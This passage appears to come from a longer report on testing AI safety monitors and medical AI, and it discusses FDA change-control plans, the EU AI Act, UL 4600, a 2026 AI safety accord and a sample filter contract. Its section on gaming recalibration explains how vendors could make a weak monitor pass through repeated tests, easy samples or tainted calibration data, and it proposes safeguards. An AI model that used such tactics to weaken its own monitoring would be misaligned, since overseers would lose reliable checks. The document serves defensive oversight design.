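One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care alarm. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms, and the plan allows this if the detection rate stays within a set margin of the original device's rate. The FDA leaves the figures blank. If the original caught 90% of deteriorating patients and the margin were 5 percentage points, the manufacturer would have to show that the new version catches more than 85%. Catching 87% of 200 deteriorating patients in a test would not be enough, because the true rate could easily be 83%.

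Comparing each version with the original also stops small losses from adding up over several updates, a risk that successive capability tests share.

Plans can also cover new equipment. Another hypothetical device analyses photographs of skin lesions from one type of camera. Its plan lets the manufacturer add phones if their cameras meet a written specification and the program performs equally well on them. The plan does not cover thermal cameras, so adding one would require a new application. A plan for breast-screening software could cover new mammography machines in the same way. It could also allow a different threshold at each site, because the FDA accepts local changes if the plan explains which local conditions justify them.

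The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer has to follow its plan once the FDA has authorised the plan. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. The requirement covers how a change is tested as well as the change itself. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer makes a permitted change but has to submit a new application because it established the correct answers by a different method from the one in the plan.

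The plan lets the manufacturer repeat a failed test if its own analysis finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. That is sensible if someone loaded the wrong file, but it also lets a manufacturer under pressure explain away a bad result.

### How companies can game a recalibration

A monitor that doesn't meet a contract's limit can still pass the test by chance, and repeating the test makes a pass more likely. Suppose the contract allows at most 10 false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 1.5% has about a 12% chance of passing one test. If the vendor runs five tests on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is nearly half. Reporting only the pass would be misleading, even though the result is true. The parties can prevent this by registering each test before it starts and counting every result.

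A vendor that assembles the sample can also lower its measured false-positive rate by choosing easy cases, because that rate depends heavily on the share of difficult prompts, as the WildGuard example showed. Someone else should draw the sample at random from the site's own traffic.

Hazardous cases in the supposedly harmless calibration set push the threshold up, which is a less visible problem. On the earlier bell curves, if 5% of the calibration cases were hazards, the 1% rule would set the threshold at about 2.95 instead of 2.33. Detection would fall from 37% to 17%, and the false-positive rate would drop to about 0.16%, so users would notice only that there were fewer alerts. This can happen by accident if an operator calibrates on a day's traffic without checking it for attacks. The FDA asks manufacturers how they prevent people from adding or deleting data to influence a model's results.

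Reusing test cases is risky too, even if nobody intends to cheat. Developers learn a little about the cases from each result, and after several rounds they may have fitted the monitor to that particular sample. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

Customers can also have a reason to distort results. If a contract pays a refund for every false alarm above a limit, the customer benefits from labeling doubtful alarms as false. Reviewers who label the cases should therefore not see the monitor's scores or know how the result affects payment.

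### Accuracy and changed systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest product rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI safety components in machines. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured this. Article 13 also requires the provider to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy. For example, if a provider knows that its program works worse with one type of camera, it should disclose this in the instructions.

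Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many uses, the provider can do this assessment itself. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption works much like the FDA's plans. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

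The definition may miss changes outside the AI system. In Scotland, the upgrade that roughly tripled Mia's recall rate changed the mammography machines' software, not Mia, so a lawyer could argue that nobody had modified the AI system. The Act's monitoring duties are more useful here. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them too. A provider that received weekly recall rates from each machine would have noticed the jump, whether or not the upgrade counted as a modification.

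Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the rules for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including recruitment, were to start on 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover were to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A contract should therefore refer to the Act as amended instead of copying a date from the original.

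### Safety rules without a pass mark

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, relies mainly on procedure. The developer must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe where it will operate. An independent assessor reviews the argument, and the developer must keep it up to date as the vehicle and its surroundings change. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum detection rate.

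The developer also tracks indicators that would show whether a claim in the safety case has stopped being true. For example, the safety case might claim that the vehicle detects at least 99.9% of pedestrians within 30 metres. If the vehicle detects only 99.5% on the road, the developer has to revise the safety case or the vehicle, even if nobody has been hurt. This approach works well for new sensors and software. But because the developer writes the claims, the result depends heavily on how demanding the assessor is, and two vehicles with very different detection rates can both conform to the standard.

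The White House's agreement with six AI companies leaves even more to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies accepted on 29 September 2026. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding.

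The companies agreed dates with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor models' alignment around critical areas so that the models do not access systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board committees only "aim" to meet by the end of January.

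The published commitments contain no error rates, test population or sample size. A company could therefore set an internal standard that allows a monitor with a 60% miss rate, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that the monitor meets it. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so more detail may follow. Until then, an auditor's report will be much more informative if it states both the measured error rates and whether the company followed its own rules.

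### Fixed numbers or local settings

A fixed number has advantages for a regulator. Buyers can compare products against it, and an inspector can check a configuration file without collecting cases or hiring a statistician. It also makes the threshold harder to loosen unnoticed, because any value other than the legal one, say 0.8, is a breach. If every hospital can set its own threshold, a manager whose staff complain about alarms can raise it a little each year, and nobody outside the hospital will know.

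These advantages matter little if the same threshold gives different results in different settings. If every hospital in Scotland had used Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117 for Mia, an inspector would have found them all compliant, even though the program would have flagged almost half of the women for recall.

A regulator can't safely assume that an approved product will achieve the typical error rates from published studies everywhere. Ciurescu and colleagues combined nine studies of breast-screening software and found that it caught 73% of cancers on average, with a false-positive rate of about 8%. But results differed widely between programmes in their larger set of studies, and neither the year of publication nor the way researchers selected the cases explained the differences, so a buyer can't avoid this variation by trusting only the newest studies.

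The main disagreement is about which number to fix. A regulator can get most of the benefits of a fixed threshold by setting limits on error rates and specifying the test method, then letting each site or vendor choose a threshold that meets those limits. Everyone can compare measured rates, and a manager who raised the threshold would exceed the limit on misses. However, inspectors would have to run tests instead of reading a file.

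Even fixed error rates may not suit every site, because base rates and the consequences of errors differ. A law can set a minimum detection rate and let each site decide how many false alarms to tolerate, or it can set loose limits on both and let contracts tighten them.

### The combined rule in three earlier cases

A screening programme could require software to catch at least 85% of the cancers found at screening and to recall no more than 15% of women. Under that rule, Mia would have failed in Scotland at its preset threshold but passed with the two local thresholds, at which it recalled 13% of women and caught 91% of these cancers. The rule would have both allowed and forced Kheiron to change the threshold.

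The rule would have been harder to apply on the day of the machine upgrade, because no images from the upgraded machines existed yet. Human readers would have had to work without the software until there were enough new images, unless the programme could process old raw images with the new machine software.

On the Philips machine in Switzerland, ProFound AI caught 27 of 35 cancers at the best cut-off for that machine. That is 77%, but with so few cancers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, so the data can't settle whether the program meets an 85% requirement. The program would come off the machine if the vendor had to prove compliance, but stay if the hospital had to prove a breach. When hazards are rare, the burden of proof can matter more than the exact limit, and a contract that doesn't assign it leaves open what happens when the data are inconclusive.

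Both limits are necessary. A contract with only a false-positive limit would have recorded the Mistral chat update, which halved detection, as an improvement.

Cheating is harder when someone other than the vendor holds the test cases. But if the software is hosted, the tester has to send the cases to the vendor's computers to get scores, so the vendor can see them. To reduce this risk, the tester can run the monitor on the customer's own computers, mix test cases into ordinary traffic, or retire some cases after every test. An independent collection can also go out of date. In London, an outside tester using the same old images as Google would not have noticed that the thresholds were wrong for new ones.

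### A sample clause for a monitor

The following clause is for a company that buys a filter for cyberattack requests from an outside vendor. The numbers are examples, and a buyer would set them based on its own costs and base rate. The contract wording is in italics.

1. *This clause covers filter version 3.2 running on language model version 5.1, with the prompt template, numerical precision and chips listed in Schedule A.* The list includes everything that could change the scores, so neither side can later argue that a new template or a compressed model was the same product. For a change of chip alone, the parties could agree to run stored prompts on both chips and skip the full test if the alarms match.

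2. *The population is all prompts sent by the customer's users in the 90 days before a test. An independent tester draws the harmless cases from it at random. Hazardous cases come from past incidents and from attacks written by the tester. Two reviewers label every case without seeing its score.* A phrase such as "typical business use" would let the vendor choose easy prompts. The miss rate applies only to the kinds of attack in the test, so the tester should report each kind separately.

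3. *At one threshold, the vendor must show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1% and the miss rate is below 30%. The vendor chooses the threshold before the test.* The words "at one threshold" stop the vendor from reporting false alarms at a strict setting and detection at a lenient one. The vendor can recalibrate as often as it likes on its own data, but it doesn't see the test cases first. It also carries the burden of proof, so an inconclusive test counts as a failure.

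4. *Each test uses 3,000 harmless and 300 hazardous cases, with no more than one harmless case from any user. The filter passes if it raises at most 20 false alarms and misses at most 76 hazards.* One per cent of 3,000 is 30, but the pass mark has to be lower to allow for luck. A filter with a true false-positive rate of exactly 1% would pass that part less than 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.5% would pass about nine times in ten. Taking one prompt per user prevents a few busy people from dominating the sample. A customer with only 200 users can't meet this requirement and would need a looser limit or a sample pooled from similar companies.

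5. *The tester repeats the test after any change to an item in Schedule A, before the customer opens the service to a new group of users or gives the model new tools, when the weekly share of prompts flagged doubles or halves, and at least every six months.* A fall in alarms triggers a test as well as a rise, because it may mean that the monitor has failed open. The six-month test is for slow changes that never cause a sudden jump. A site with only a few alarms a week should use monthly counts, since its weekly figures could double by chance.

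6. *The vendor gives 30 days' notice of every update, with a description of the changes and access to the new version. It keeps the old version available for 90 days after release. For an urgent security fix, it gives notice on the same day.* Notice without access would tell the customer that the scores might change but not by how much. The overlap leaves time to test, correct a failure and test again. The exception for urgent fixes is necessary because waiting 30 days could leave a known hole open, but the vendor should have to explain each use of it.

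7. *Until a new version passes, the customer keeps using the old one. If the old version is unavailable or has itself failed a test, the assistant runs without access to code execution or outside networks, and human reviewers check flagged prompts. A missing score or an error counts as an alarm. If no version passes within 60 days, the customer may end the contract without penalty.* People under pressure to keep a service running will probably choose the least disruptive fallback, so it is better to agree on one before anything fails. Restricting the assistant limits the damage from attacks that a faulty filter would miss, which extra reviewers can't do if the filter never flags them.

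8. *For each version, the vendor records the threshold, the date and reason for every change to it, and the calibration scores. The tester records every test it starts, including failures and tests that someone stopped early. Both keep these records for three years and give them to the customer on request.* The raw threshold belongs in the records, where an auditor can see whether someone has moved it, but no particular value is a breach. Recording every test prevents the vendor from repeating it in private until one passes. The records should also compare each version's detection with that of the first version that passed, as the FDA recommends.

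9. *The vendor pays for tests caused by its updates and for repeats after a failure. The customer pays for tests caused by its own changes. They share the cost of the six-monthly tests and of tests after an unexplained change in alarms. The tester's fee does not depend on the result.* If the customer paid for everything, the vendor could release frequent small updates at no cost to itself, and the customer would be tempted to skip tests. The cost is substantial. If two reviewers spend a minute each on 3,300 prompts, labelling takes 110 hours. A vendor that has to pay for this may combine its updates into a few large releases, which would delay improvements. Reusing some of the labelled prompts would make testing cheaper, but the vendor would then have more chances to learn what is in the test.
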